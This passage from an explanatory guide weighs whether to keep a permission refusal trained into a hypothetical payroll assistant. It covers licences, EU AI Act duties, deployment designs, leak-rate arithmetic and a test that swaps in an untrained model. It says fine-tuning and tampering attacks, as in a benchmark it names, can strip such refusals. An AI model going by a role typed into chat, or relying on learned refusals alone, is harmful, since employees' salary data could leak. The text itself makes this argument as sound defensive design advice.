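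Under a separate AI Act rule, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A customer that turned the salary assistant into a tool for choosing whom to promote could fall under this rule even if it trained the model very little or not at all. Data protection law also still applies, and an employer can't escape responsibility for staff salary data by blaming the supplier's model.

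Common model licences do little to protect trained permission behaviour. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, requires people who distribute a modified version to include the licence and mark the files they changed. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also restricts certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version to begin its name with "Llama". Neither licence requires a new safety test after fine-tuning, though Meta tells developers in the model card to run safety tests suited to their own application before deployment.

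A supplier selling the salary assistant should ask for more in its contract, for example that customers repeat the two-role test after every change to the weights, the system prompt or the role format. The model card should give both error rates at release, the changes the supplier tested and the exact role line. These measures won't stop an attacker, but an honest customer would learn from them that the permission behaviour may not survive fine-tuning.

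### The salary assistant in three settings

**With hosted fine-tuning**, the supplier should keep salaries in the payroll database and out of the training data. When somebody asks about pay, software should check the account's role in the company's login system, never a role typed into the chat, and fetch only the figures that role permits. If the company needs the model to learn from confidential personnel documents, the provider can train a separate adapter on them and load it only for human resources. The provider controls the server, so fine-tuning the assistant on tickets can't switch off either safeguard.

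When the weights are on the customer's own machines, the same design still works against the warehouse clerk, who can type questions but can't alter the server. That customer, the clerk's employer, now controls the runtime and has to maintain the login check and the payroll connection. The supplier can provide the software and a test, but can't promise that the employer will leave the check switched on.

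If a payroll adapter is on the same disk as the rest of the model, anyone who can read that disk, including an administrator, can load it. The employer should keep the adapter on a server restricted to human resources or, preferably, query the database instead of using an adapter. AdaLoc wouldn't solve this, because it locks the whole assistant.

**With open weights**, the public release should contain no real salaries and no payroll adapter. The supplier can include the trained permission but should assume that somebody will remove it, since attackers in TamperBench substantially weakened the refusals of every model tested. A company that downloads the assistant can connect it to its own payroll system behind its own access check, so other people who download the model cannot reach that company's data.

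### Whether to keep the trained permission as well

There is a good case for keeping a learned refusal as a backup to the outside check. Suppose employees without permission make 10,000 restricted requests a day and a mistake in the database rules lets 10 of them through. If the assistant still refuses the clerk in 96 of 100 cases, as in the earlier invented example, an average of 0.4 salaries a day would leak. For the customer whose fine-tuned model answered the clerk 35 times in 100, an average of 3.5 would leak, which is much worse but still fewer than the 10 that would leak without any learned refusal.

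This calculation assumes that the outside check and the model make unrelated mistakes. If the login system wrongly identifies the clerk as human resources staff, both will receive the wrong role and will probably allow the request. The trained permission is more useful when the role is correct but the data is in the wrong place, such as when somebody has saved a payroll spreadsheet in a folder that every employee can search. The outside check lets the clerk open it, but the model may still recognise the salaries and decline to repeat them.

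A second layer also adds false denials. For example, the second customer's fine-tuned model often refused requests from human resources that the payroll system would have approved. That customer should repair the model's permission behaviour or remove it.

The main argument against keeping trained permissions is that they may make people careless with data. A supplier whose assistant refused the clerk on every test question may decide it is safe to include salaries in the training data. A customer may then fine-tune or merge the model without repeating the test. None of the experiments measured whether people behave this way, but they show how misleading a good result at release can be. The risk seems large enough that nobody should cite a trained permission as the reason for giving a model restricted data.

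A supplier can check whether the system depends on the assistant's learned refusals by temporarily replacing the assistant with a version that has had no permission training. The supplier leaves the login system, database and other controls in place and asks the salary questions from the clerk's account. If the clerk gets a salary, the supplier should fix the access controls before shipping the system. If the clerk gets nothing, the supplier can put the permission-trained model back as an extra layer of protection.
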